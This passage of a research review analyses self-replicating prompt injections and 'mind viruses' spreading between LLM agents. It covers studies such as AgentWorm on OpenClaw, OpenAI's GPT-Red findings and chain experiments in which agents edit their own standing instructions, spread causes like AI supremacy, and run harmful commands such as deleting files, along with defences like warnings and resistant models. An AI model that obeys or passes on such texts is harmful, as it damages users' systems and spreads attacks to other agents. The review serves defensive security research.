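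Gu and colleagues also worked out when such a spread dies out. In each round half of the agents ask questions, and only they can pass on the image. Let β be the chance that an infected questioner infects an uninfected partner, and γ the chance that an infected agent loses the image in a given round, for instance because newer images push it out of the album. The infected share x then changes at the rate

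dx/dt = βx(1 − x)/2 − γx

The image persists only if β is greater than 2γ, and the infected share then settles at 1 − 2γ/β. If γ is 0.1, three quarters of the agents end up infected when β is 0.8, and the image disappears when β is 0.2. Early on, an infected agent infects β/2 others per round and stays infected for 1/γ rounds on average, so β must be greater than 2γ for each infected agent to infect more than one other.

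Above that threshold, the image spreads so fast that, in the ideal case, reaching a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than reaching a million. The agents' conversations differed, but the image passed between their albums unchanged, so selection had no variants to act on.

In *AgentWorm*, first released in March 2026 as ClawWorm, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tried both kinds of copying in one experiment. They tested OpenClaw, an open-source platform with more than 40,000 active installations, whose agents keep their standing instructions in files and exchange messages on many services. The researchers ran the unmodified software on an isolated network with five models. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent saved the text among its own instructions, carried out the harmful command in it after a restart, and passed the text on. The success rate was 63% across 2,250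 trials, ranging from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with MiniMax-M2.5. In all of a further 90 trials, the saved text was still in place after five restarts.

The text could spread by three routes: a web page that agents shared a link to, an add-on that agents recommended to one another, or messages in which each agent wrote the text out. On the first two routes, ordinary software preserved the wording. The researchers ran 30 chains of up to five hops for each route. The table lists these chains alongside the single trials with MiniMax-M2.5, the study's default model.

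| Route | Text passed on in single trials | Successful hops in chains | Mean chain length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page | 87% | 86% | 4.1 |
| Add-on | 97% | 96% | 4.8 |
| Message written by the agent | 99% | 74% | 3.0 |

Two routes performed almost identically in single trials and in chains, but the success rate of messages fell from 99% in single trials to 74% in chains. Single trials started from the original text, whereas most hops in the chains started from a copy that a model had written, so the drop suggests that those copies worked less well. Zhang and colleagues also found that the wording became vaguer and less authoritative as it passed through more models.

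The study describes this damage as progressive, but the averages do not establish that. If the first hop always succeeded and every later one had a 74% chance, the mean chain length would also be 3.0, so most of the loss could have come at the first rewriting. The consistent direction of the changes also suggests mutation bias, like the pull towards milder language that Perez and colleagues found in retellings. The study reports only the general trend and does not compare copies with their own parents, as a test of inheritance would require.

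The text might still persist among real agents even though the chains averaged only three hops, because each host in a chain had one successor and a single failure ended the chain. If each host wrote to five others and 74% of them took up the text, each host would produce an average of 3.7 new ones. Damaged copies would probably reach fewer new hosts than intact ones, so selection could remove some of the damage.

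The same arithmetic gives 4.8 new hosts for a text that spreads through add-ons. If both versions started in equal numbers, the add-on version would outnumber the message version by nearly four to one after five rounds, as long as uninfected agents remained plentiful. The version that spreads best would then also vary least, as in Hintze's population of small models.

### Where the variants came from

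Some of these studies compared different versions of a prompt, but the researchers wrote those versions themselves, so the differences did not arise through copying. In their simulated towns, Lee and Tiwari tested two versions that differed only in one instruction, which affected how highly the agents' memory system ranked the text. One version spread through the whole town and the other died out within three turns. That instruction must therefore have caused the difference in spread. Adamic and colleagues could not get this kind of causal evidence from Facebook posts. However, Lee and Tiwari's two versions never competed with each other.

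When a model reproduced the prompt incompletely, Lee and Tiwari called the result a "deformed infection" and counted it as a failed attack. GPT-4o had fewer such failures than GPT-3.5. Some deformed copies may still have been able to spread, and an experiment on evolution would have followed them. One kind of change did pass from copy to copy in the data theft task, where agents added what they had found to a field in the prompt. But the researchers had designed the prompt to collect this information, and the additions did not make the prompt more likely to spread.

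*AgentWorm* compared texts containing three different harmful commands. Success rates ranged from 57% to 69%, with 750 trials for each command. That gap is much too large to be chance in samples of this size, although Zhang and colleagues describe success as independent of the command. The texts may still have spread equally well, because a trial also counted as a failure if the agent refused to run the command. With Kimi-K2.5, agents ran the command in 48% of trials and passed the text on in 55%. An agent can therefore pass the text on without running the harmful command, so the command could decay like the unused story in Hintze's genomes.

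The researchers adapted the text by hand to test it on a second platform, Hermes Agent, where it succeeded in 57% of 60 trials. Editing by hand is closer to how programmers revised computer viruses than to the accidental changes in chain letters.

OpenAI used a model to write self-copying prompts automatically. It published a post about them, titled *Self-replicating prompt injections exist*, on 25 September 2026. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the injections in June while training GPT-5.6 against GPT-Red, a model that searches for new prompt injections. OpenAI rewards GPT-Red when an injection works and rewards the defending models when they resist it and finish their task. For this search, OpenAI added the goal of making the target repeat the injection where others could read it.

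*OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that the agents copied injections into their own emails and files, but that OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tool calls and found no sign of the injections in real security incidents. One example, labelled "multi-hop", involved a single agent reading several items in succession rather than a chain of agents. Each example therefore shows one agent reproducing an injection, but does not show whether a second agent would have obeyed the copy.

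GPT-Red's training used a score that rewarded injections that got themselves copied. The reward changed GPT-Red, and the updated model then wrote new injections instead of modifying copies of earlier ones. The training resembles breeding in that it rewarded successful copying, but the injections did not descend from one another and so could not inherit anything. OpenAI has since made self-replication one of the attacks that its future models face in training.

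### Tendencies that pass without the text

*Thought Virus* (2026) concerns a different kind of transmission, subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's tendency from output that has no obvious connection to that tendency. According to Papadopoulos and colleagues' summary, an infected agent can shift the dispositions of the agents it talks to without either side detecting the change.

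This falls outside the definition of a self-replicating prompt, because no host writes out the prompt or a working version of it. Inheritance is still possible, because offspring could resemble their parents in behaviour. Researchers would have to measure that behaviour directly, since comparing messages would not reveal the resemblance. They would also need a control group of agents that had talked to agents without the disposition, in case agents running the same model drift in the same direction anyway.

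### Answers to the three questions

The table covers the demonstrations in which agents passed on text or an image.

| Study | What made the copy | Extent of spread | Did hosts copy it? | Did copies inherit changes? | Did some variants spread more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, Morris II | Email store, then the model's writing | One hop per trial | Yes | Not tested; only identical copies counted | Not tested |
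| Gu and colleagues, Agent Smith | Software that saved an image | Nearly all of a million agents | Yes | No changes to inherit | One image used |
| Lee and Tiwari, Prompt Infection | The model's writing | Whole towns of up to 50 agents | Yes | Only additions to a built-in field | Yes, between two versions written by the researchers |
| Zhang and colleagues, AgentWorm | Web page, add-on or the model's writing | Up to five hops, the limit of the test | Yes | Possibly; wording drifted on one route | Success differed between versions written by the researchers |
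| OpenAI's disclosure | The agent's emails and files | One agent | Yes, once | Not tested | GPT-Red generated the variants |

Agents will copy a text that asks them to, and in *AgentWorm* the copies worked well enough to infect further agents. The evidence on inheritance is more limited, mainly because most of these studies released one fixed text and scored its copies as successes or failures. There is some evidence of selection, including a case where a small difference in wording decided whether a text spread. No study has yet shown such a difference arising by accident during copying and then displacing the original.

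### How realistic the settings were

Critics can fairly object that the early experiments made copying too easy. Cohen and colleagues wrote their own email assistant, which stored, retrieved and answered messages without anyone's approval. Zhang and colleagues call such settings "toy sandboxes". *Compositional Threat Analysis* makes the narrower point that Morris II needs no click from the user but does need an application that automatically saves, retrieves and acts on the message. The review concludes that the Morris II study showed such a worm was feasible but did not observe one on public email systems. The objection applies even more strongly to Agent Smith, in which the agents did little besides share images.

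Later work removed some of these simplifications. *AgentWorm* used real software with its default settings, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) reports worms spreading through stored files between several agent platforms in production use. Researchers have also found the necessary behaviour in widely used products. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* reports that the security company Radware discovered a flaw in ChatGPT that allowed worm-like spread, and that OpenAI patched it on 16 December 2025. In July 2026 the programmer Simon Willison described Håkon Måløy's finding that Copilot for Word, Microsoft's writing assistant, could copy hidden instructions from a source document into a new one. The copied instructions could then affect later documents even without the original document.

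These findings show that an application need not be purpose-built to copy such a text, but they are weaker evidence of how far the text would spread. Zhang and colleagues projected that their worm could reach most of 40,000 OpenClaw agents, but they assumed that each infected agent would contact five others per cycle. They also allowed up to three attempts per target, and with Kimi-K2.5 only 22% of trials succeeded at the first attempt, compared with 40% overall. They acknowledge that real channels are full of other messages, that people may notice odd requests, and that some operators change the default settings, all of which would slow the spread.

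To check whether the experiment's default settings were realistic, the researchers examined OpenClaw configuration files that users had published online. They found 36 backups and 14 active deployments, none of which limited the commands the agent could run or isolated it from the files on its computer. The default settings were therefore realistic for these users, although people who publish their configuration files may be less cautious than most.

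The choice of model may matter more, and the models that surrounding agents run could largely determine how quickly a text spreads. Willison also reported on a public challenge in which about 2,000 people tried to extract a secret from an OpenClaw agent by emailing it. The agent ran Claude Opus 4.6 and was explicitly told not to obey emails that asked for secrets or for changes to its own files. All 6,000 attempts failed. The challenge did not test self-copying, but if self-replicating prompts failed as consistently, each host would have to reach thousands of other agents for a text to spread. *AgentWorm* tested no model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so its 63% success rate is compatible with this result.

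## The 2026 mind virus experiments: what changes as the text is passed on

The tests on email assistants and OpenClaw agents mostly recorded whether a copy worked, and seldom followed copies that contained errors. In experiments released in August 2026, Papadopoulos and colleagues, from Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL, let altered copies keep spreading. They followed ideas and instructions for up to 20 hops and examined what remained. A mind virus is an idea or goal with no fixed wording, so it can survive a complete change of text.

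The researchers developed their starting texts with a program that had a language model write variations and kept those that spread best. The agents then copied these texts themselves, so the changes described below arose as one agent passed the text to another.

### Six agents on one project

In the first setting, six agents worked through a queue of programming tasks for a shared project, with 30 turns each. They could write files in a common workspace, send each other private messages and keep notes in a memory file. One agent had different standing instructions that gave it a cause and a drive to spread it. Messaging was this agent's only tool, so at first the cause could reach the others only through conversation.

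The causes were the welfare of whales, the welfare of AI systems, the supremacy of AI over humans, and the supremacy of one country (China, Germany or the United States). In one run, after the first agent told them about whales, agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, began writing code to translate whale calls and planned to contact whale researchers, though they had no email. One agent that had started with ordinary instructions messaged other such agents about the project, passing the idea on a second time.

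However, it was hard to get second hops, in which a colleague passes the cause on to another agent. The first agent did much of the spreading itself and could keep repeating its message to the same colleagues. When the researchers let it contact only one colleague, who could contact everyone else, few agents adopted the cause, because the spread usually failed at that colleague. The project therefore shows that one agent can win over its team, but provides little information about copies of copies.

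### A chain of brief meetings

In the second setting, the virus chain, almost every copy is made from another copy rather than from the original. Each agent has its own isolated computer, which holds an empty memory file and a file of standing instructions. The software loads the instructions at the start of every session, and the agent can edit them. Two agents meet, take ten turns each and may exchange messages. The software then erases the conversation, so an agent can carry into its next meeting only what is in its files.

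The researchers put only the starting text in the first agent's standing instructions. The agents it met had OpenClaw's default instructions, which contain general guidance on being helpful and handling a user's data carefully. Agents that became infected went on to meet new agents at the next hop, and the researchers dropped the rest.

A text that spread well would soon have too many hosts to simulate, so the researchers fixed the number of meetings at each hop and divided them evenly among the current hosts. With ten meetings per hop, two infected agents would each meet five new agents at the next hop. The share of meetings that produce a new host is an estimate of p, the probability in the spread condition c × p > 1.

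This arrangement also allows selection, unlike the retelling chains of Perez and colleagues, in which every text had exactly one successor. A version that infects more of the agents it reaches supplies more of the hosts at the next hop, and because the number of meetings is fixed, other versions supply fewer.

### How the researchers judged infection

In the coding project, the software warned each agent at the end that it was about to lose its conversation and gave it one more turn to write in its memory file. A language model then scored the file from 0 to 3 for signs that the agent had taken up the cause, and only a 3 counted as infection. The researchers had also tried judging the whole transcript, but the results were noisy because agents sometimes played along in messages without convincingly adopting the cause. When they tried asking questions after the session instead, some models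 reacted with surprise.

Under the coding project's scoring rules, an agent that only retold a story about whales scored 1. To score 3, it had to add something of its own, such as a new argument or a plan to protect whales. An agent that relayed the message perfectly would therefore have counted as uninfected, so the infection rates measure persuasion better than they measure copying.

The researchers counted infections in the chain differently for beliefs and for actions. For beliefs, which they followed over ten hops, an agent counted as infected if its files contained something likely to be passed on, whether or not the original belief had survived. They measured the belief separately by giving the agent a turn to look through its files and then asking it questions meant to bring the belief out. A language model scored each answer 0, 1 or 2. One question asked for tips on shutting down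 a group of outdated agents. In an answer that scored 2, the agent said it was the wrong mind to ask because it had just read files in which agents promised to treat each other as having inherent worth.

When a text asked for an action, a language model judged whether the agent's files reflected the original text and would lead the agent to spread it. This rule is stricter because a copy that could still spread but had lost the action might not count.

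The most useful feature of the design is that it scores spread and belief separately. Cohen and colleagues counted only identical copies of their email worm, so a changed copy that still spread would have counted as a failure. Using the belief questions to decide who was infected in the chain, as some of the study's other experiments did, would have caused the same problem.

### Steady spread and a fading message

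The researchers first released the texts they had bred for the coding project into the chain. Those on AI supremacy and German dominance did not infect the first new agent, and the one on whales rarely spread past a few hops. The other three lasted all ten hops, which surprised the researchers because the texts had not been bred for hosts that lose their conversations. But the hosts scored low on the belief questions, and their scores tended to fall over successive hops.

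The researchers then bred new texts in the chain itself, this time also favouring those that kept the belief intact. Some of these preserved most of the belief over many hops. Others lost it, even though they had done well in the short tests used for breeding. The share of meetings that produced a new host did not fall as the belief faded.

One text about the rights of AI systems lost its position on rights and kept only the practice of taking the next agent seriously and asking it to do the same. The original message of another was that agents depended on American technology. By the late hops, agents were telling each other that they depended on the Linux system they ran on, and the message no longer mentioned America.

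To see how this can happen, suppose that at each hop a copy has a 10% chance of losing whatever makes hosts pass it on, and a separate 10% chance of losing its message. Copies that hosts no longer pass on leave no descendants, so they lower the infection rate by the same amount at every hop and their defect never accumulates. Copies that have lost only their message spread as well as before, so missing messages accumulate. After ten hops, every surviving line of copies can still spread, but only about 35% (0.9^10) still carry the message. The very small models in Hintze's single lineages likewise kept copying themselves while the story and facts they carried decayed.

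On this account, selection was already removing copies that could not spread from the chains. That is enough to preserve a trait, but adaptation also requires inherited differences in how well the surviving copies spread. A steady average is not evidence of such differences, and could even come from the models, if they tend to pass on almost any note of this kind that they find in their own files. A test for inherited differences would compare hosts at the same hop to see whether those infected by the most successful spreaders also spread the text more successfully.

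### Merging and retelling

Papadopoulos and colleagues trace the changes to two causes. The first is merging. Agents, especially Claude Haiku 4.5, often added the new material to their standing instructions instead of replacing them, so their next message drew on both. After several hops, one text about AI supremacy reached new agents from a host that introduced itself as resourceful and direct, qualities from OpenClaw's default instructions.

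Merging resembles the way Word viruses picked up users' own macros, but the result is more uniform. Every new agent in the chain had the same default instructions, so every merger pulled the text in the same direction. In the terms used for the recipe cards, this is mutation bias. Agents with varied instructions would pull different copies in different directions, which would give selection more variants to act on. The researchers expect that such a mixed population would also make the original message harder to preserve.

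The second cause is that agents retold the idea in their own words, and each retelling tended to condense it and shift it towards something the agents found more acceptable. Perez and colleagues found a similar shift in their chains, where toxic language disappeared within a few steps. Texts that agents copied word for word mostly stayed stable in both content and ability to spread.

Retelling can reduce a text's ability to spread. The researchers also built a private imitation of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and filled it with posts that six agents had written earlier. An agent could pick up the text only by reading a post and pass it on only by writing a new one. Some texts infected the agent that read the original post. But when agents did the copying themselves, no text infected an agent at the second hop, and a harmless test text also failed to spread that far. The new posts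 drew so much from the surrounding discussions that little of the original request remained. Infection through a post was difficult even with the original wording, so almost any change was enough to stop the spread.

Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, found another pattern with subliminal prompting, which uses unrelated tokens to bias a model towards a concept. The bias weakened as it spread through a network of six agents, but it persisted. In that experiment the bias itself spread, whereas a mind virus has both a message and something that leads hosts to pass it on. These two parts can fade at different rates.

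### How many contacts sustain the spread

For texts requesting an action, the study reports how often agents passed the text on, grouped by where they had saved it.

| Host | Share of infected hosts | New agent infected | Failed because of the host | Failed because of the new agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | – | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later host, text in standing instructions | 88% | 55% | 23% | 22% |
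| Later host, text in other files | 12% | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The average for later hosts is

p = 0.88 × 0.55 + 0.12 × 0.17 ≈ 0.50

A host therefore has to meet about two agents that do not yet carry the text (1/0.50) to keep it spreading. Two such meetings per host would keep the number of new hosts about level from one hop to the next. Three would increase it by half at each hop, so one host would lead to about 60 new hosts at the tenth. This holds as long as the mix of hosts remains 88 to 12 and there are enough uninfected agents to meet.

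The result depends heavily on where agents save the text. Each agent would need 1.8 meetings if all of them saved it in their standing instructions, but about six if all of them saved it in other files. An agent reads its standing instructions at the start of every session, but it may never open another file, or may open it and ignore what it finds. Hosts that saved the text in other files mostly failed for this reason, and often did not try to pass it on. This is not necessarily true of beliefs, since the text about AI welfare spread just as well through separate files.

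*AgentWorm* left open whether messages that agents write themselves lose their effect gradually or all at once. In the virus chain, the infection rate dropped a little at the second hop and then stayed mostly constant. The researchers attribute the drop mainly to merging with the default instructions.

The drop came from hosts that did not pass the text on, rather than from less convincing copies. When hosts that did not try to pass it on are excluded, the first agent infected 62% of the agents it met, and later hosts with the text in their standing instructions infected 71%. The comparison is rough, because the hosts that did try may have had the best copies.

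Two contacts is a low threshold, but the setting made transmission easy. The software introduced the agents to each other, and most had no other task. The texts were also the best the breeding had produced, and the researchers had bred nearly all of them on one of the two main test models. Results differed greatly on other models, and a short warning in the new agent's instructions brought p close to zero.

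### Evidence of adaptation over 20 hops

Papadopoulos and colleagues looked for adaptation in Appendix H of the study. Each of the four texts they used contained an instruction to create a file advertising a cryptocurrency, make a programming tool label the files it handled, delete a user's files, or run an installation script from an unknown source. Each text went through 20 hops with 20 meetings per hop. Between hops, the researchers erased the memory file and everything else except the standing instructions. They call this very artificial, but it left only one file per agent to compare.

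All four texts reached the last hop. To measure change, the researchers calculated what share of the six-item sequences in each copy also appeared in the original. The labelling and deletion texts changed occasionally, but the changed versions soon died out, and most of the final copies were identical to the original. The other two texts accumulated changes. Copies of the installation text kept only part of the original, and their similarity to it settled at a low level. Copies of the advertising text split into two groups, one that diverged completely and another that stayed closer to the original but gradually moved away from it.

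The researchers then sorted the final copies into strains and tested each in 50 new meetings. They left out the labelling text, which had produced only one slightly different strain. Some strains of the advertising and installation texts spread better than before, and the researchers concluded that selection can improve a mind virus even at this small scale.

Some of the changes were clearly inherited. In one case, agents signed the text before passing it on, so the copies carried a growing list of earlier hosts. Lee and Tiwari's self-copying prompt also collected additions from its hosts, but its designers had given it a field for these, whereas here the agents started the list themselves. Some late copies of the advertising text included a statement that readers were free to change it. The researchers suggest that this may have helped the text evolve by encouraging further variation, but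 they did not test the idea.

Evidence that selection produced the better strains is weaker, because at least three other explanations are possible.

The simplest explanation is chance. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026), a mathematical study of text that models repeatedly reuse, treats drift and selection as separate mechanisms and shows that drift alone reduces the range of forms in circulation. The effect would be strong in a population this small. If half of the 20 meetings succeed, each hop has about ten hosts, each meeting two new agents. Even if all versions spread equally well, on average only about two of the ten hosts at the first hop would have any descendants at the twentieth. One might expect this process to produce the two groups of advertising texts. Chance would also tend to outweigh any advantage in spreading smaller than about 10%.

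Testing the strains separately partly answers this objection, because it measures how well a strain spreads regardless of how common it became. But 50 meetings give an imprecise measurement. If a strain's true infection rate is 50%, its measured rate will typically be off by about seven percentage points, and the measured rates of two strains would have to differ by about 20 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. Picking the strain with the highest measured rate also tends to overstate how well it spreads, by about eight points on average if five strains all have a true rate of 50%.

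The third possibility is that the strains really were better, but mostly for reasons other than selection. Agents interpret the text they copy. If a model tends to rewrite a text into a form that it would accept itself, and the next host runs the same model, copies could become more infectious at every hop without any competition between versions. The belief texts did change in this direction. Chains in which every copy has exactly one successor would distinguish this explanation from selection, but the appendix includes none. It also lacks a comparison like Hintze's 30 simulated lineages, in which a program made the mutations instead of the model.

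Appendix H clearly shows variation, and the accumulated signatures show that copies can inherit changes. It also offers some evidence that inherited differences affected how well a strain spread. Only the file of standing instructions passed between hops, so any real difference between strains would have to come from its text. All three of Godfrey-Smith's conditions were therefore probably present for two of the four texts, and no published demonstration of self-copying prompts has come closer to showing evolution by natural selection. However, the experiments have not shown that the strains that were better at spreading became common because of that advantage. Repeating the 20-hop runs many times, with and without competition, could settle whether they did.

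Changed versions of the labelling and deletion texts kept disappearing. Selection may have removed them because they spread less well. If so, it was preserving the original texts, as it does most working genes. The changed versions could also have disappeared by chance, since most new variants in a population of ten hosts die out even when they are harmless.

### The researchers' own reservations

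Papadopoulos and colleagues describe both settings as somewhat artificial. The coding agents began in an empty workspace and did not collaborate very naturally. Agents in the chain started with almost no history and one other agent already connected, which encouraged them to talk to it. They could talk for ten turns or more, whereas real agents may exchange only a message or two. The spread calculation also relies heavily on agents being able to edit their own standing instructions, which not every real agent can do.

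Other simplifications could have worked against the mind viruses. The agents had few tools and little time, so they could not pursue a goal or persuade others for long. The researchers did not test agents with long histories and many files, and do not know whether these would help or hinder the spread. More existing material would give a text more to merge with, so the text would probably change faster than it did in the chain.

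The published error bars also understate the uncertainty at later hops, because they are calculated as if the hosts at the previous hop were fixed. A second run of the same chain would have had different hosts carrying different copies. This matters most for the claim that spread held steady while the message faded, which depends on comparing early hops with late ones.

Most of the experiments used Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers chose because they were fast and relatively susceptible. A language model wrote all of the starting texts, and its writing had particular tendencies, including recurring themes. The researchers therefore regard their texts as examples of what can spread in such settings, without claiming that they are typical or the most effective. Mind viruses that arose among agents without a designer might change quite differently.

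## Warnings, filters and resistant models as selection pressure

A defence reduces the number of new hosts a text reaches, and it may also change which versions of the text survive. A warning that stops every version ends the process, but if some versions get through, they supply the next generation, and the text may become harder to stop. Doctors face the same problem with antibiotics, and an experiment on bacteria shows how much the outcome depends on whether the antibiotic concentration rises in steps or all at once.

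### Bacteria on stepped doses

In *Spatiotemporal microbial evolution on antibiotic landscapes*, Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016) filled a 120 by 60 centimetre dish with bands of growth medium, covered by a soft layer that bacteria could swim through. The outer bands contained no antibiotic. The next bands inwards contained three times the dose of trimethoprim that stops ordinary *E. coli* from growing, and the dose rose tenfold with each further band, up to 3,000 times the stopping dose in the middle.

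The bacteria spread from the outer bands until they reached a dose that stopped their growth. They stayed there until a resistant mutant appeared, and its descendants spread into the next band. The bacteria reached the highest dose in 10 days. With another antibiotic, ciprofloxacin, they took 12 days to reach 20,000 times the stopping dose. Later experiments with stepped doses gave similar results. In *Beta-lactamase dependent and independent evolutionary paths to high-level ampicillin resistance*, bacteria crossed five doses of ampicillin within 9 days. In *Deciphering Common Genetic Pathways to Antibiotic Resistance in Escherichia coli*, they reached 1,000 times the stopping dose of two other drugs in 9 and 13 days.

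Baym and colleagues then varied the dose steps on a new plate. In some parts, bacteria faced the high dose directly, and in others they first had to cross a single band with a lower dose. Without that middle band, they never adapted to the high dose of either drug. Partly resistant mutants appeared in a narrow zone where a little antibiotic had seeped across the boundary, but their descendants got no further. With a middle band, the bacteria could adapt, though less readily when the band's dose was too high.

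The middle band helps because partly resistant bacteria can multiply there. Suppose that surviving the high dose takes two mutations, each of which occurs once in ten million cell divisions. Both will occur in the same division only once in a hundred trillion divisions. But if bacteria with the first mutation divide a billion times in the middle band, about a hundred of their offspring will also acquire the second.

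Two other findings are relevant to copied text. Bacteria with a defect in a gene for proofreading DNA arose at least six times. They accumulated mutations faster than the others but reached the highest dose at about the same time, so the extra variation did not noticeably speed up adaptation. Some of the most resistant mutants arose behind the advancing front, where their relatives blocked them from spreading. When Baym and colleagues moved these mutants ahead of the front, the mutants grew where the leading bacteria could not. Similarly, a prompt variant's ability to survive a filter helps it spread only if its host writes to agents that the filter protects.

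### Leaky and strong defences

The effect of a defence against a copied text depends on how many new hosts each host still produces. Suppose a filter reduces this number to an average of 0.9. A hundred hosts then produce 90 new ones, which produce 81, and so on, for a total of about 900 new hosts before the text dies out. If the filter reduces the number to 0.1, the total is only about 11. Each new copy is another chance for a change that gets the text past the filter, so the weaker filter allows about 80 times as many chances as the stronger one, even though the text dies out in both cases.

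Strong filters can nevertheless favour resistant variants more than weak ones do. If a filter stops 50% of the copies of an ordinary version and 25% of the copies of a variant, the variant leaves 1.5 times as many copies. If the filter stops 99% and 95%, the variant leaves five times as many. But if each host sends the text to ten agents that would all accept it without the filter, the variant in the second case produces only 0.5 new hosts per host and soon disappears too. The nearest equivalent of the middle band is a defence weak enough for a partly resistant version to keep spreading.

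Some defences apply equally to every version. Cross reports that outside commentators advised companies to limit which agents have tools for writing and to restrict tools that send material out. These measures reduce the number of agents a host can reach regardless of the text it carries, so no version gains an advantage from its wording. But they also limit what agents can do for their users.

### A one-paragraph warning

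Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a defence that does depend on the text. They used the virus chain, where pairs of agents meet briefly and keep only their files. The researchers added a paragraph to the standing instructions of agents that had not yet met the text. In it, they warned that some agents carry ideas that spread themselves, and told the agents to refuse if asked both to do something and to pass the request on to the next agent. They used their first draft of this paragraph. The four texts requesting an action almost completely stopped spreading.

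In many cases, the warned agent also cured the infected one by persuading it to rewrite its standing instructions. One cured agent noted in its file that another agent had found a self-replicating protocol there, and reminded itself not to follow instructions from that file blindly. The study does not report a rate for these cures. In the equation that Gu and colleagues used for Agent Smith, these cures would raise γ, the rate at which infected hosts recover, while the warning would lower β, the rate at which infected hosts infect others.

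Other changes to the agents' situation had smaller effects. Agents with blank standing instructions were easier to infect than agents with work to do. Work helped mainly because infected agents turned to leftover project files instead of passing the text on. Agents were also more suspicious when the researchers presented the meeting as part of a social network. Giving an agent a well-defined personality, such as a pirate's, did not protect it.

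A warning can stop a text without reaching every agent. In the chain, later hosts infected about half of the unwarned agents they met. If a share w of all agents have the warning, the warning always works, and each host meets c agents at random, each host produces 0.5c(1 − w) new hosts on average. The text dies out if

w > 1 − 2/c

With five meetings per host, 60% of agents would need the warning, and with twenty, 90% would. Cures would reduce these shares. The shares would be misleading if agents were clustered, because a text could persist and keep producing variants among unwarned agents that mostly talked to each other.

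### Breeding against the warning

Papadopoulos and colleagues tried to breed texts that could overcome the warning (Appendix C). They ran their breeding program for each of the four actions, using Claude Haiku 4.5. After 15 generations and more than 150 texts, none had spread beyond one hop. They do not say whether these figures apply to each action or to all four together.

In the vast majority of cases, the first agent could not convince any warned agent. Occasionally a warned agent carried out the action but refused to pass the text on. One new version of the text advertising a cryptocurrency made a single hop in about 5% of tries. The model that wrote the variations had access to the full conversations, including the refusals, so it had the information needed to identify why its earlier texts had failed.

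The researchers think the warning worked broadly because it is about requests to be passed on, and every successful text had to contain a clear request of this kind. Texts without one soon stopped spreading. By contrast, early antivirus scanners often looked for patterns that programmers could change without affecting how a virus spread. The researchers do not rule out that someone could defeat the warning, but they expect that slight changes to its wording would then restore the protection. They think defenders currently have a large advantage.

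### How much 150 failures can show

Suppose that the 150 texts were independent trials, each with the same chance q of spreading beyond one hop. The chance that all of them would fail is

(1 − q)^150

If the success rate q were about 2%, 150 independent attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, and less often if q were higher. So 150 independent failures would put the success rate below about 2% with 95% confidence.

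However, the trials were not independent. The breeding program normally started with nine texts. In each generation it kept the best three and had a language model write three variations of each. Most of the texts were therefore closely related, and a weakness in one parent could have caused dozens of failures. In the extreme case, all the descendants of a starting text would succeed or fail together, so a search that began with nine texts would amount to nine trials, and nine failures would only put the success rate below about 28%. The real upper limit for texts of this kind is probably between that figure and the one for independent trials, because the model rewrote the texts considerably and the program favoured parents that differed from one another.

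The program also normally tested each text in only three meetings at each hop. A text with a 5% chance of infecting a warned agent would fail in all three of its first meetings about 86% of the time. The search could therefore have missed texts that worked rarely, but not many that worked often.

The model wrote its variations to overcome the warning, whereas copying errors are accidental and would probably overcome it less often. But nearly all of the variations came from a single model with strong habits of style, so they cover only a small part of what people or other models could write.

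Even a valid upper limit of 2% on the success rate would not rule out many successful texts in a very large population. If one text in 10,000 could spread among warned agents, 150 independent trials would produce no successes 98.5% of the time, but a million different variants would include about 100 that could spread. Ruling out a success rate of one in a million with the same confidence would take about three million independent trials without a success.

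A text can produce a million variants only if it is already spreading widely, and the warning prevents that spread among agents that have it. The number of agents without the warning therefore matters as much as the exact success rate. A successful variant would also have to get past one warned agent after another, and its copies would have to inherit whatever made it work.

Every agent targeted in this search had the full warning. This resembles the part of Baym and colleagues' experiment in which bacteria faced the high dose directly and failed to adapt. The search is good evidence that the warning works when every agent has it, but it does not test a network where protection varies between agents.

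### Differences between models

Agents run on different models, so some are already better protected than others. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that susceptibility varied widely depending on the model, the text and the setting.

| Model | Text on AI supremacy, coding project | Texts requesting an action, virus chain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Immune | Immune |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | – | Very resistant |
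| GPT-5.4 | Immune | About as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Immune | Susceptible |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Susceptible | Susceptible |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected the texts even when the researchers put them in its standing instructions, deleting them and warning the agent it met. Gemini 3.1 Pro was less resistant when its standing instructions were blank. Both models treated self-replication itself as harmful, whatever else the text requested. The researchers also failed to breed texts against Sonnet with blank standing instructions, even for harmless actions. They suggest that Sonnet behaves as if it always had the warning.

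The results for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 show that a model can resist one text and pass on another. No overtly harmful belief spread through Haiku in the chain, but Haiku passed on a text that led it to delete a user's files. A single resistance score for each model would hide these differences.

Texts bred on one model often failed on another. Texts bred on Haiku usually worked on Gemini 3 Flash, which was easier to infect, but texts bred on Gemini 3 Flash worked less often on Haiku. A text meant to make agents reveal secrets sometimes worked on Gemini 3 Flash but failed completely on Haiku, even after several attempts at breeding. In the researchers' imitation of the social network Moltbook, one text relied partly on conventional malicious code to copy itself. It completed a hop about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% with GPT-5.4, and it did not work on Haiku.

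In a mixed network, agents running resistant models limit spread in the same way as warned agents. Suppose a quarter of all agents run a susceptible model, and a text infects half of those agents and none of the others. A host would then need to meet eight agents at random, on average, to produce one new host. In a company where every agent runs the susceptible model, it would need to meet only two.

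A mix of models could also act like bands with different doses. A text that circulates among susceptible agents keeps producing variants, some of which reach agents running more resistant models. Adaptation would require models of intermediate resistance, and changes that helped with one model would also have to help with the next. The second condition is doubtful because of the poor transfer between models. The jump from Haiku to Sonnet is also steep, more like the plate without a middle band.

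### Defences that change over time

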